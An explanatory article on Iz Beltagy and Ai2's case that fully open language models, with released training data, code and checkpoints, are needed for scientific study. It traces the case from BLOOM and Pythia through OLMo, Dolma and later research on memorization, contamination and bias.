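# Iz Beltagy's argument that fully open models are needed for language model science

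## Kinds of model release and Beltagy's path to OLMo, up to early 2023

Iz Beltagy is a computer scientist who led research on the open language model OLMo at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). He and his co-authors argue that to study a model scientifically, researchers need its training text, its training code and the copies its developers saved during training, as well as its weights (the numbers it learns in training).

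Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) published the claim in *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*. They describe full access to open models as "critical to the scientific study of these models", including their biases and risks as well as their abilities. How far they are right depends on what an outsider can do with each part of a model, so it helps to know where the parts come from.

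### From raw text to a finished model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it scores a passage of $T$ tokens by multiplying together the probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of them, until it assigns high probability to real text. A program can then use the model to write by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the passage.

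Developers begin by collecting text. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models, in February 2023. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that 67 percent of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest came from a second web corpus that had already been filtered, along with code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The researchers then removed duplicate lines and non-English pages from the Common Crawl text. They also trained a small classifier to recognize the kind of page that Wikipedia cites as a reference, and discarded the pages it rejected.

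Choices like these determine what text is left out of a model's training. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier corpus whose block list, aimed at pornography, also removed LGBTQ+ text and African American English. Someone with only the finished model might notice that it handled such text badly, but would struggle to trace the problem to a word list. The filtered corpus and the filtering code together could settle the question, and a developer can publish both or neither.

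In pretraining, the next stage, the developers cut the corpus into sequences, shuffle them and feed them to the model in batches, changing the weights a little after each batch. In Pythia, a suite of research models, each batch held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the run lasted 143,000 batches, or about 300 billion tokens. Besides the final weights, the developers end up with the training code, settings such as the learning rate, logs, and a record of which text the model saw at which step, called the data order.

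Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in the run. Developers save them partly to recover from failures. While BLOOM was in training, one or two of its graphics processors (GPUs) failed in a typical week, so the team saved a checkpoint every three hours to avoid losing much work. Scientists can use the same files to study how a model changes during training. If they also have the order of the training data, they can examine what data a model had been trained on by the time it acquired a skill or memorized a passage.

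A newly pretrained model can continue text but follows instructions poorly. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, selected dataset. The BLOOM team did this with prompts built from 83 datasets, using at most 13 billion tokens, compared with 366 billion for pretraining. Developers then have a second set of weights and a second dataset to release or withhold.

Evaluation comes last and produces test prompts, scoring code and raw results. If the training corpus contained the test questions, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. The direct way to check is to search the corpus.

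In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorts the components of a model release by use. Some give access to the model itself, some (training data, documentation, evaluation results) help with analyzing its risks, and some (training code, configuration, logs) help with replicating it. These categories overlap on training data, which matters for Beltagy's argument. Solaiman points out that nobody can replicate the same model without its entire original training data, even with all the replication components.

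### API-only, open-weight and fully open

Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Three kinds of release are enough for the present question.

In an API-only release, the model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it text and get text back. OpenAI released GPT-4 this way in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency. Everyone else could measure the model's behavior but had to guess at its causes.

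Guesses of this sort sometimes succeed. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) found in *Pythia* that a commercial model, Jurassic-1, had been trained on a public corpus called the Pile. They attacked the model's API until it output training text, then confirmed the finding privately with the developers. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a closed model's training data, but this was a laborious way to get one fact, and the researchers still relied on the developers to confirm it.

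An open-weight release lets people download the model's weights. Touvron and colleagues released LLaMA to the research community this way, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters (weights). Researchers could run it on their own machines, fine-tune it and examine its internal computations, and Touvron and colleagues noted that the 13-billion version fitted on a single GPU. They trained LLaMA only on publicly available text and published the share that came from each source, but they did not publish the dataset itself. Readers could therefore learn that two-thirds of the text came from Common Crawl, but not check whether a particular page had passed the filters.

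A fully open release also includes the pretraining data, the training and evaluation code and the intermediate checkpoints. By early 2023 this was usual for small models and for organizations founded to be open. Solaiman tracked releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers had become more closed since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Solaiman also found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly relatively open, unlike the powerful ones from large companies.

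"Open source" is a looser term than "fully open", even in its official sense. Under the Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition, developers must describe all the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and list where to get any data that is public or for sale, but they don't have to release all the data. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat stricter rule, that data developers may legally reshare "must be shared", with an exemption for material like medical records.

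The Initiative's reasoning is largely compatible with Beltagy's. It concludes that people can modify a system without some of the data, but concedes that training data is important for studying one, which is the use that the OLMo team cares about. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia and OLMo passed, but Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, did not.

### BLOOM and Pythia

OLMo was not the first model released with its data and code. Groeneveld and colleagues, who introduced OLMo, name BLOOM and Pythia as the most open of the earlier releases.

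BLOOM, from 2022, was built by BigScience, an open collaboration in which more than 1,200 people registered and hundreds contributed directly. The project was a response to the fact that a few rich organizations built nearly all large language models, mostly in English, while most researchers were excluded. BigScience used a French public grant of supercomputer time to train a model with 176 billion parameters on 46 natural and 13 programming languages. It released the weights, intermediate checkpoints, the code and a running log of what went wrong in training.

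BLOOM's data was harder to release. Its corpus, ROOTS, combined 498 datasets, and Le Scao and colleagues could distribute only 223 of them directly because of licenses, privacy risks and agreements with the people who had supplied the text. Researchers who needed the rest had to apply through a sign-up form. The license for the weights also forbids 13 kinds of use, so the Open Source Initiative thought that BLOOM would probably pass its test only under different legal terms. By the strict standard, BLOOM falls a little short of fully open because its makers took other people's rights in the data seriously. Any developer who promises to release everything faces the same conflict with data rights.

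The shortfall affected other research almost immediately. The Pythia team considered ROOTS as a possible multilingual corpus but ruled it out, partly because it was not publicly available when training began.

Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI and its partners published in April 2023, had the narrower purpose of supporting experiments on language models. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed, for 16 models in all. Within each set, every model saw the same data in the same order. The team published 154 checkpoints per model (by its own count, BLOOM models had as few as 8) and a tool that rebuilds the exact contents of every training batch. It also kept the design uniform across sizes, even where it expected this to reduce performance somewhat.

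The paper's three case studies are the best early evidence of what researchers can learn when they have a model's checkpoints, training data and code. In one, the team went back to a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training, changed most of the masculine pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones, and trained the last 7 or 21 percent again. Measured gender bias fell on the benchmark the team had targeted. This is a controlled experiment on the cause of a bias, and it requires all three. Researchers with only the weights can fine-tune a bias away, but they can't repeat part of the original training with a single thing changed.

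The team then tested whether the point at which text appears in training affects how likely a model is to memorize it, a question that can only be answered if the data order is known. They found no effect. Memorized sequences occurred over the course of the run much as random events do at a constant rate (a Poisson process), so a developer gains nothing by moving sensitive text to the start or the end. The remaining study examined how the frequency of a term in the training data relates to a model's performance on tasks that involve it. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a correlation appeared after about 65,000 steps, 45 percent of the way through training. It was largely absent in smaller models. Earlier researchers had seen the correlation in finished models but couldn't tell when it began because they lacked frequent checkpoints.

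The Pythia models were comparatively weak. The largest had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while the largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. BLOOM was large enough, but Touvron and colleagues judged that it and the other models trained on public data were not competitive with the best closed models. In the spring of 2023, researchers had to choose between a model with known data and a strong model with downloadable weights, and findings about the first might not apply to the second.

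### Beltagy before OLMo

Beltagy came to this problem as a model builder, and his early work suggests that researchers can do a lot with released weights alone. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token attends to every other, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) lets most tokens attend only to a window of neighbors, while a few chosen tokens still attend to the whole text, so computation grows in proportion to length. The model handled 4,096 tokens, eight times the limit of its predecessor BERT. The team continued pretraining from the released checkpoint of an existing model, RoBERTa, instead of starting from scratch, and that was enough to develop the method and show that it worked.

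The BLOOM paper from BigScience, by contrast, names Beltagy among its major contributors, a category for people who gave the effort more than a fifth of their time or without whom the model would not have happened. It also lists Beltagy in the group that chose the model's architecture. That group's own paper, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), marks Beltagy and Julien Launay, of the company LightOn, as joint supervisors. For that paper, the group trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on different corpora and compared their average accuracy over 27 tasks.

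Two of the team's comparisons show the trouble with closed data. After 300 billion tokens of the Pile, their model scored 43.46 percent. GPT-Neo, an open model of the same size trained on the same corpus, scored 42.94, so the choice of corpus could not explain the difference. Babbage, a model that OpenAI offered through its API, scored 45.30. The team thought better data was the likeliest reason, but could not investigate further because the training set of GPT-3, the family to which Babbage was supposed to belong, was neither public nor reproducible. The team also took Babbage to have 1.3 billion parameters because its scores resembled published ones, but could not confirm that the API served the model those scores described. Babbage's lead over the team's model was under two points and mattered little for BLOOM. But in this paper, which Beltagy supervised two years before the OLMo paper,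 the team met the same obstacle that his later argument is about.

In the first months of 2023, Ai2 debated whether it needed to train a large model of its own and whether it could. In February it was offered two million GPU hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. That was roughly twice the GPU hours used to train BLOOM, though on different chips. Beltagy became research lead of the new project, OLMo, in March.

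He has since become co-founder and chief scientist of a startup that makes AI shopping agents for online retailers. The startup was still called Spiffy in February 2025, when UC Irvine's *AI for Personalized Brand Engagement* (2025) appeared, and was called Envive by September, when Axios (2025) reported its $15 million funding round. It is unclear when Beltagy left Ai2. The company biography in Spiffy's *Iz Beltagy* places the OLMo post "before Spiffy", but the two overlapped, since the startup raised money in 2023 and the OLMo paper of 2024 still gives Ai2 as his affiliation. GeekWire still described him as a lead researcher at Ai2 after the startup changed its name.

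## The argument and the first OLMo release, 2023 to 2024

Beltagy has said little in public about open models outside the papers he co-wrote, and what he has said is more general than the argument in those papers. On June 29, 2023, he and Dirk Groeneveld, OLMo's engineering lead, were guests on *Building an open source LM, with Iz Beltagy and Dirk Groeneveld* (2023), an episode of Ai2's research podcast, NLP Highlights. According to the episode's written description, they discussed how people usually build large language models, what it means to open-source one, and what new research questions that makes possible. The description does not include what Beltagy said about these topics.

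His clearest statement came in May 2024, when he accepted an award for OLMo from a Seattle technology news site. Beltagy recalled in his speech, printed in shortened form by GeekWire (2024), that the team had initially wondered whether open models had any place among dominant proprietary ones. A year later, he said, it was clear that open models were "playing an active role in advancing the research and engineering of AI". That claim could also apply to models released only as weights.

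Beltagy later returned to Ai2 from his startup, again as research lead of the Olmo team. Ai2's announcement *Open by design* (May 2026) quotes him on his plans, which include new model architectures and larger pretraining runs. In the same announcement, the institute, rather than Beltagy, argues that researchers who lack a model's weights, training data and methods "are left studying a black box". The best sources for the reasoning behind that claim are the OLMo and Dolma papers of 2024, which Beltagy wrote with dozens of colleagues.

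### The premises

Neither paper sets out its case as a formal argument. Put together, they come to roughly this:

1. The developers of the most capable models withhold important details of how they made them, and most developers who release weights still withhold the training data. (Both papers state this.)
2. Researchers need those details to explain a model's abilities, limits, biases and risks. (Both papers state this.)
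3. Researchers can't recover the details from the weights, or can't recover them well enough. (Implied.)
4. People outside the companies that build the models should be able to do this research. (The OLMo paper favors "broad participation" but does not argue the point at length.)
5. Findings about an open model will carry over to the models that people actually use, if the open model resembles them and is about as capable. (Mostly implied, though the Dolma team designed its corpus around it.)

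The conclusion, which the OLMo paper states outright, is that the research community needs access to "powerful, truly open" models.

There is solid evidence that developers withhold their training data. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Dolma* and found that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, in some cases not even its size. The developers of Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen released weights, but neither the data nor enough detail to reproduce it.

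The claim that weights can't make up for the missing details is harder to assess, because it could mean that certain research is impossible with weights alone, or only that it is harder and its results are less certain. Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the OLMo project with Noah Smith, took the stronger view when the model came out. In a press statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Truly open source LLM from AI2 to drive critical shift*, she said that without training data researchers "cannot scientifically understand how a model is working", and compared their position to studying the solar system without a telescope.

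The papers sometimes say that research needs open data and sometimes only that research is harder without it. The abstract of the Dolma paper says that closed data makes research "challenging", while its introduction calls open data "necessary" for analyzing how the makeup of a corpus affects a model. Groeneveld and colleagues make the weaker claim, writing that missing data has made it "difficult to support certain threads" of research. Neither claim fits every kind of research, as a comparison by type of question shows.

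| What the developer releases | Questions it opens | What final weights alone allow |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did the model see this passage or test question, and how often? What in the text could explain a bias? | Prompting the model to repeat text; measuring the bias |
| Checkpoints | When did an ability or a bias appear, and how fast? | Measuring it at the end of training |
| Data order | What had the model just read when it changed? | No direct way to tell |
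| Training code and logs | Can another team repeat the run, or repeat it with one change? | Running and fine-tuning the finished model |

The strong reading is close to true by definition for reproduction, as Solaiman's point about replication implies. Memorization fits the weak reading better. A researcher with only the weights can often show that a model has memorized a passage by getting the model to produce it, but cannot tell how many other passages appeared equally often in the training data and were not memorized.

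The OLMo team encountered the contamination problem in its own results. It fine-tuned OLMo on a set of instructions called TÜLU and compared the result with TÜLU 2, which is Llama 2 fine-tuned in the same way. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, TÜLU 2 scored 50.4 percent and OLMo 47.3. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest that contamination may have helped Llama 2, because Meta had reported that its training data included MMLU test material. They add that the TÜLU instructions were designed mainly for Llama models, which might also explain the gap. The team needed only the models' weights to measure the gap, but it would have wanted to search Llama 2's training data to work out how much of the gap came from contamination. It knew the data included test material only because Meta had reported it.

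Some arguments for OLMo don't show that a model must be fully open. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of both papers, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that research on OLMo is more likely to last than safety research on ChatGPT, whose results hold only until OpenAI patches the model. That is a good reason to prefer a model that nobody can change remotely, but any downloadable model, including Llama 2, has this advantage. Lambert's other examples, tracing a model's output to its sources and finding test questions in the training text, do require access to the training data.

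### What Ai2 released in February 2024

LUMI, where Ai2 trained some of the models, had announced that the release would include the data, the code that created it, the model, the training code, the training curves and the evaluation benchmarks. Ai2 released all of these. The largest part was Dolma, which the team made by cutting about 200 terabytes of raw text down to 11.

| Source | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
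|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 3,734 | 2,479 |
| GitHub (code) | 210 | 411 |
| Reddit (social media) | 377 | 89 |
| Semantic Scholar (papers) | 38.8 | 70 |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 0.056 | 6.0 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Total | 4,367 | 3,059 |

These counts, from Soldaini and colleagues, use LLaMA's method of splitting text into tokens. The OLMo paper uses a different method and reports 2,668 billion tokens, so the "three trillion" figure depends partly on how the text is split.

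For the web pages, the team began with 25 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2020 to 2023. It used a language classifier to discard pages that were probably not in English, which removed 62 percent of the data. It also deleted paragraphs, mostly headers and menus, that recurred across many pages. These two steps reduced the data from 175 terabytes to 28. The team then applied rules for prose quality, such as dropping paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, and used two more classifiers to remove hateful or sexual sentences. It also removed duplicates before mixing the sources.

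To choose among such rules, the team trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens of differently filtered text and compared their scores. It found, for instance, that the punctuation rule worked better alone than the full set of rules it came from. The team acknowledges that "quality" filters select text by "inherently ideological" criteria, and that existing methods of detecting toxic language discriminate against minority groups. Critics can check for such effects in Dolma by running the filtering code with a rule switched off and reading the text that is restored.

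Ai2 trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and its main 7-billion-parameter model on 2.46 trillion. It released more than 500 checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart, with tools for reconstructing which text each model was trained on at each step. It trained the 7-billion model twice, once on AMD chips at LUMI and once on NVIDIA chips, and by 2 trillion tokens the two versions performed almost identically. This was a modest reproduction, since the original team ran it with its own code, but few developers had published even that much.

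Ai2 released OLMo under permissive licenses. It used Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, for the model and code, and its own ImpACT license for the data, according to Willison (2024) in *Open Language Models (OLMos) and the LLM landscape*.

Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledge that, for lack of space, they did not provide extensive logs of training runs that diverged or failed. The omission matters to anyone who wants to learn how to build a model, because failed attempts may make up most of the work. Ai2 estimated in 2026 that in some cases 82 percent of a training effort goes into exploration rather than the final model.

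OLMo also had to perform well enough for findings about it to be useful. On eight tests of common sense, reading and elementary science, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.3 percent, compared with 70.5 for the Llama 2 model of the same size and 63.0 for Pythia's nearest equivalent. OLMo therefore closed most of the gap between Pythia, whose training data was known, and Llama 2, a popular model with downloadable weights, at least at this size and on these tests. On MMLU, OLMo scored only 28.3 percent before fine-tuning, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. By June 2024 the team had raised this score to 52 percent with better data and training.

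### A worked example: one document, two checkpoints

The following case is an illustration, not an experiment that the OLMo team reports. It uses the batch size in the main text of the OLMo paper, 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

$$2{,}048 \times 2{,}048 = 4{,}194{,}304 \text{ tokens per step}$$

Two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart therefore bracket about 4.2 billion tokens. (An appendix gives 2,160 sequences for the 7-billion model, which would make it 4.4 billion.)

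Suppose a researcher wants to know what OLMo learned from a single web page, 2,000 tokens long, about a flood in a small town. A search of the training data finds one copy. The data order shows that the model read it at step 300,400, so the researcher loads the checkpoints from steps 300,000 and 301,000 and asks how much probability each gives to the page. For a document $d$, the change is

$$\Delta(d)=\log p_{301{,}000}(d)-\log p_{300{,}000}(d)$$

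If $\Delta(d)$ is large, the page may be the reason. But the model also read some two million times as much other text between the two checkpoints, and it may simply have become better at predicting local news. The researcher therefore collects similar pages $c$ that the model did *not* read in that interval and subtracts their average change:

$$\text{effect of reading } d\;\approx\;\Delta(d)-\overline{\Delta(c)}$$

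This is still an estimate, since the comparison pages will never match exactly. For a firmer answer, the researcher can restart training from step 300,000 twice, once with the flood page and once with other text in its place, and compare the two models at step 301,000. The whole run took nearly 590,000 steps at this batch size, so each restart takes less than a five-hundredth of the original training compute. The Pythia team's pronoun experiment worked on the same principle but changed much more of the data.

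Later checkpoints would show whether the model forgot the page, and the data order would show whether the model trained on it again. This is possible because the run continued past the end of its 2-trillion-token sample and began repeating the sample.

If the researcher has only the final weights, they can measure the probability the finished model assigns to the page, but that probability has several possible explanations. If it is high, the model may have memorized the page or trained on the same story elsewhere, or the prose may be easy to predict. If it is low, the model may never have trained on the page, or may have learned it and then forgotten it. The researcher could fine-tune the finished model on the page to see what changes. That is a valid experiment, but it measures how the page would affect a trained model, not how it affected the model during training.

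### Copyright and privacy

The most practical objection to fully open models is legal. Any developer who trains on other people's text makes copies of it, but one who publishes the corpus also distributes those copies and lets people search it for their own writing or name. The more useful the release is to researchers, the easier it is for someone to build a complaint from it. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI creating an open generative AI language model* reported in 2023 that the OLMo team was already working with Ai2's legal department and outside legal experts.

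Soldaini and colleagues avoided Books3, a collection of books that Meta had used to train LLaMA, because it was at the center of copyright lawsuits. They also filtered out personal information, a step not mentioned in the published recipes for earlier models. OLMo's vocabulary therefore includes special tokens that stand in for the personal details the filters masked.

Neither adjustment removes the risk. Groeneveld and colleagues write that the corpus probably still holds copyrighted work, private details about people and toxic passages, and that no available method can remove them completely. A publisher also cannot recall a corpus that thousands of people have downloaded.

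The adjustments also weaken the argument for openness, because they make Dolma less like the data behind the models that people use. The Dolma team wanted to follow existing recipes as closely as possible so that findings would generalize. Without Books3, Dolma's only dedicated source of books is Project Gutenberg, whose public-domain texts make up 0.2 percent of the corpus. This leaves relatively little material for studying how readily a model memorizes recent novels, which is one of the questions that matter in the copyright disputes. The filters also limit privacy research, because they remove some of the text whose memorization would be most worrying.

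It is hard to say how much this matters. Soldaini and colleagues followed other developers' practices "to the extent they are known", but the project's premise is that those practices are mostly unknown. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how closely Dolma resembles the data behind GPT-4. Findings about how training works in general, such as how a model forgets, are therefore more secure than findings that depend on exactly what a corpus contains.

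A developer could also give vetted researchers access to the data without publishing it, as BigScience did with the parts of BLOOM's corpus that it couldn't distribute freely. That would preserve much of the scientific value at lower legal risk. But someone has to decide who gets access, and the researchers with the most critical questions may be the least likely to get it.

### How Ai2 has restated the claim

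Ai2 kept to the same policy with OLMo 2, releasing the weights, full training data, code and logs for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. By then the argument was as much the institute's as any one researcher's. In November 2026 Ai2 introduced Olmicro, a set of five small models for studying how abilities develop. It wrote that researchers often get only the final weights, without the checkpoints, data or code "needed to understand how the models developed". This claim is narrower than Hajishirzi's in 2024 that nobody can understand how a model works without its training data. It is also easier to defend, because researchers can learn a good deal about how a finished model works from its weights, but the weights contain no record of the steps that produced them.

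## What researchers learned from open data and checkpoints, 2024 to 2026

In *Who gets to understand AI?* (July 2026), Ai2 cited outside studies of clinical bias, knowledge cutoffs, benchmark scores and drug names as evidence that its policy works. All of the studies used OLMo models, and Ai2 concluded that in every case "a fully open model was essential". The papers only partly support this conclusion. Several of the researchers did need open training data, but the clinical study used only the weights, and parts of the others worked equally well on models with undisclosed data.

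### Repeating a training run

It is unclear whether anyone has used OLMo's materials to repeat a training run. Ai2 itself trained its 7-billion-parameter model twice, on up to 1,024 AMD processors at LUMI and on 216 NVIDIA processors at MosaicML, with almost the same results. The comparison was useful because both LUMI and its AMD chips were new. The team told Interconnects that it had to guess whether a fault was in its own code or in the machine.

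Groeneveld and colleagues estimate that the two runs used 239 megawatt-hours of electricity, 135 on the AMD chips and 104 on the NVIDIA ones, not counting debugging, tuning and downtime. The Llama 2 model of the same size used 74 megawatt-hours. Anyone who wants to verify OLMo's training from start to finish has to pay for a run on this scale, which many university groups cannot afford. The first complete run took 35 days, but by the time of OLMo 2 the team could train the same model in three.

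No outside group appears to have repeated an OLMo run exactly. AMD, which had given Ai2 the computing time to get started, came closest. AMD (2024) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, using OLMo's design and 1.3 trillion tokens of Dolma, and published scripts that extract the exact text it used. Its model averaged 48.77 percent on a set of reasoning tests, compared with 49.3 percent for Ai2's latest model of that size, which used more than twice as much computation. AMD changed the amount of data, so this was not an exact reproduction, but it showed that other people can build a comparable model from the published materials.

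The first OLMo paper included little about failed runs, but the team later described one from early 2024, when it tried to train a 70-billion-parameter model. The run stalled after about 1.3 trillion tokens. Groeneveld told Interconnects that the gradient norm, a measure of how sensitive the loss on each batch is to changes in the weights, kept rising slowly, and that training diverged whenever it reached 0.4, whatever the team changed. The 7-billion-parameter model had the same symptoms in a milder form, so the team could test each fix on it in about 12 hours.

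The OLMo team compared its model with Amber, a model from the LLM360 project that had trained smoothly. Amber's makers had published its data and setup, so the team could try out the differences one or two at a time until training was stable. The biggest change was to how the team set OLMo's initial weights. The original method had looked better than the standard one in trials of 100 to 200 billion tokens and caused problems only much later. This is a strong example of openness helping other researchers, in this case Ai2's. Amber's weights alone would have shown them that a stable run was possible, but not how to get one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) later devoted a chapter to stability, which reports that documents full of repeated text can destabilize training.

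### How a model learns and forgets a fact

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) made fuller use of the checkpoints than any other study here. The team, mostly from the Korean university KAIST, used GPT-4 to write passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon, so that OLMo could not have seen the facts before. They resumed OLMo's training from checkpoints at roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens and added the passages to the ordinary Dolma batches. They added some passages once, some ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and some ten times in different wording.

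After each step the researchers measured $\ell$, the log probability that the model gave to the correct ending of a test sentence. To measure forgetting, they calculated how much of the gain was left $t$ steps after its peak:

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell(t_{\text{peak}}+t)-\ell(t_{\text{before}})}{\ell(t_{\text{peak}})-\ell(t_{\text{before}})}$$

$R$ is 1 at the peak and reaches 0 once the model has lost everything it gained from the passage.

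Each time the model trained on a passage about an invented fact, the probability it assigned to that fact jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text. Exact repeats raised the probability more than rewordings did, but their effect faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were at about the same level. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. Surprisingly, late checkpoints gained no more than early ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model retains a fact only if it sees it again before forgetting the last exposure, which would explain why models learn so little about rare subjects. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment covered only invented facts and a short stretch of training.

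All of this work required more than a model's final weights. The researchers say they chose OLMo because Ai2 had published its checkpoints, the order of its batches and its optimizer states, which are running averages of past updates that influence the next one. Minjoon Seo, one of the researchers, says in Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) that among sufficiently good models OLMo "has been the only model that does this". Pythia and Amber offered much the same materials, so his claim depends on what counts as sufficiently good.

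Memorization researchers have also used such materials, and Walsh and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Antoniades and colleagues as an example. People often want to know where a model's answer came from. OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 released in 2025, searches the training data for passages that match the answer word for word. A match shows that the text was in the training data, which outsiders usually can't establish for Llama, but it does not show that the passage caused the answer. A stock phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model may have learned the fact from a rewording that the search cannot find. Proving causation would require retraining the model without the passage, or inserting a new one as Chang and colleagues did.

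### Test questions in the training data

To keep test text out of training, a developer has to compare it with billions of documents. A Bloom filter makes this cheap. It is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. The developer runs each test paragraph through several hash functions, each of which turns the text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. Then the developer runs every training paragraph through the same functions and looks up the bits. If any of them is 0, the paragraph is certainly not in the test. If all are 1, it probably is. With $m$ bits, $n$ test paragraphs and $k$ hash functions, the chance of a false alarm is about

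$$\left(1-e^{-kn/m}\right)^{k}$$

With ten bits per test paragraph and seven hash functions, that comes to 0.8 percent.

Before training OLMo, the team removed every document that contained a paragraph from Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from 585 domains, including newspapers and Reddit forums. The team could then say that training on the test text had not inflated OLMo's score, except possibly on the code portion, which the method did not cover. It could not say the same of Llama 2's score.

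*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, estimates that 24 percent of the questions in MMLU appear word for word in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1 percent for the first OLMo. The OLMo team had earlier suspected that contamination explained Llama 2's lead on MMLU. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the copied questions than on the rest. But Llama 3.1 also did better on them, by 10.9 points in science and technology and 14.2 in the humanities. Llama 3.1 may have trained on them too, or they may be easier. *Gaperon* leaves the cause open, and an outsider would need Llama's training data to determine it.

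A Bloom filter also misses anything reworded, because changing a single word changes the positions the hash functions produce. Earlier work on open corpora, including *What's in My Big Data?*, the 2024 paper behind the search tools released with OLMo, had concentrated on exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples from which a model could learn to solve a test question even though the wording differs. For example, one test exercise asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's data contained another program that did the same thing using different names.

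The researchers converted all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data, into vectors that place texts of similar meaning close together. They then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. No standard filter, including Olmo 3's own, removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half the puzzles in the ZebraLogic test, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

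The researchers tested whether duplicates raise scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on copies of half of each test and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

| Test | Before | After exact copies | After semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 87.3 | 86.0 to 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 43.4 | 28.4 to 36.8 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 |

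The effect is large for MuSR and absent or negative for ZebraLogic. On MBPP the duplicates also raised the model's score on a separate coding test, from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, which looks more like ordinary learning than inflation. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers added MuSR duplicates at about the rate they had estimated from Olmo's data, 4 in 10,000 for each question. Scores on unseen questions were then 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training, for Olmo 3 and for two Qwen models. (Part of Olmo's gap arose because the clean model got worse.)

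The researchers could measure the effect of duplicates on Qwen without its training data, because each clean run and its contaminated counterpart started from the same model, so whatever Qwen had already seen affected both. They could not tell how many duplicates were already in Qwen's corpus or how far these had raised its published scores. They could count duplicates only in Olmo's data, and they warn that concluding from this that Olmo is unusually contaminated would create "a perverse incentive against transparency".

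### Bias, drug names and knowledge cutoffs

Ai2 names the institutions behind the clinical example in its post, but not the paper. The most likely match is *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* by Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) of Northeastern University. They had OLMo write 1,000 short patient descriptions for each of several conditions. In these descriptions, 98 percent of sarcoidosis patients and 94 percent of multiple sclerosis patients were women, compared with about 64 and 76 percent of actual patients in the United States.

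To find where the model represents gender, the researchers used activation patching, copying internal values from one run of a model into another and observing the effect. They took values from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them, at double strength or more, into a middle layer of the model while it was writing about a condition. Every patient it described was then male, and in the example they print, the rest of the description hardly changed. The model's representation of race was more spread out. By patching race into real hospital notes, the researchers found that OLMo predicted a risk of depression more often for Black patients than for white ones, by 8.25 percentage points on average, though the gap varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

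All of this work requires access to a model's weights but not to Dolma, OLMo's training data. Ahsan and colleagues explain that they used OLMo instead of GPT-4 because they needed access to a model's internals, which Llama would also have given them. Two of the same researchers later studied racial bias in Google's Gemma 2, an open-weight model. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) identifies a single internal feature in each of two Gemma models that tracks whether a patient is Black. Using that feature alone, the researchers could distinguish Black patients' records from white patients' with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

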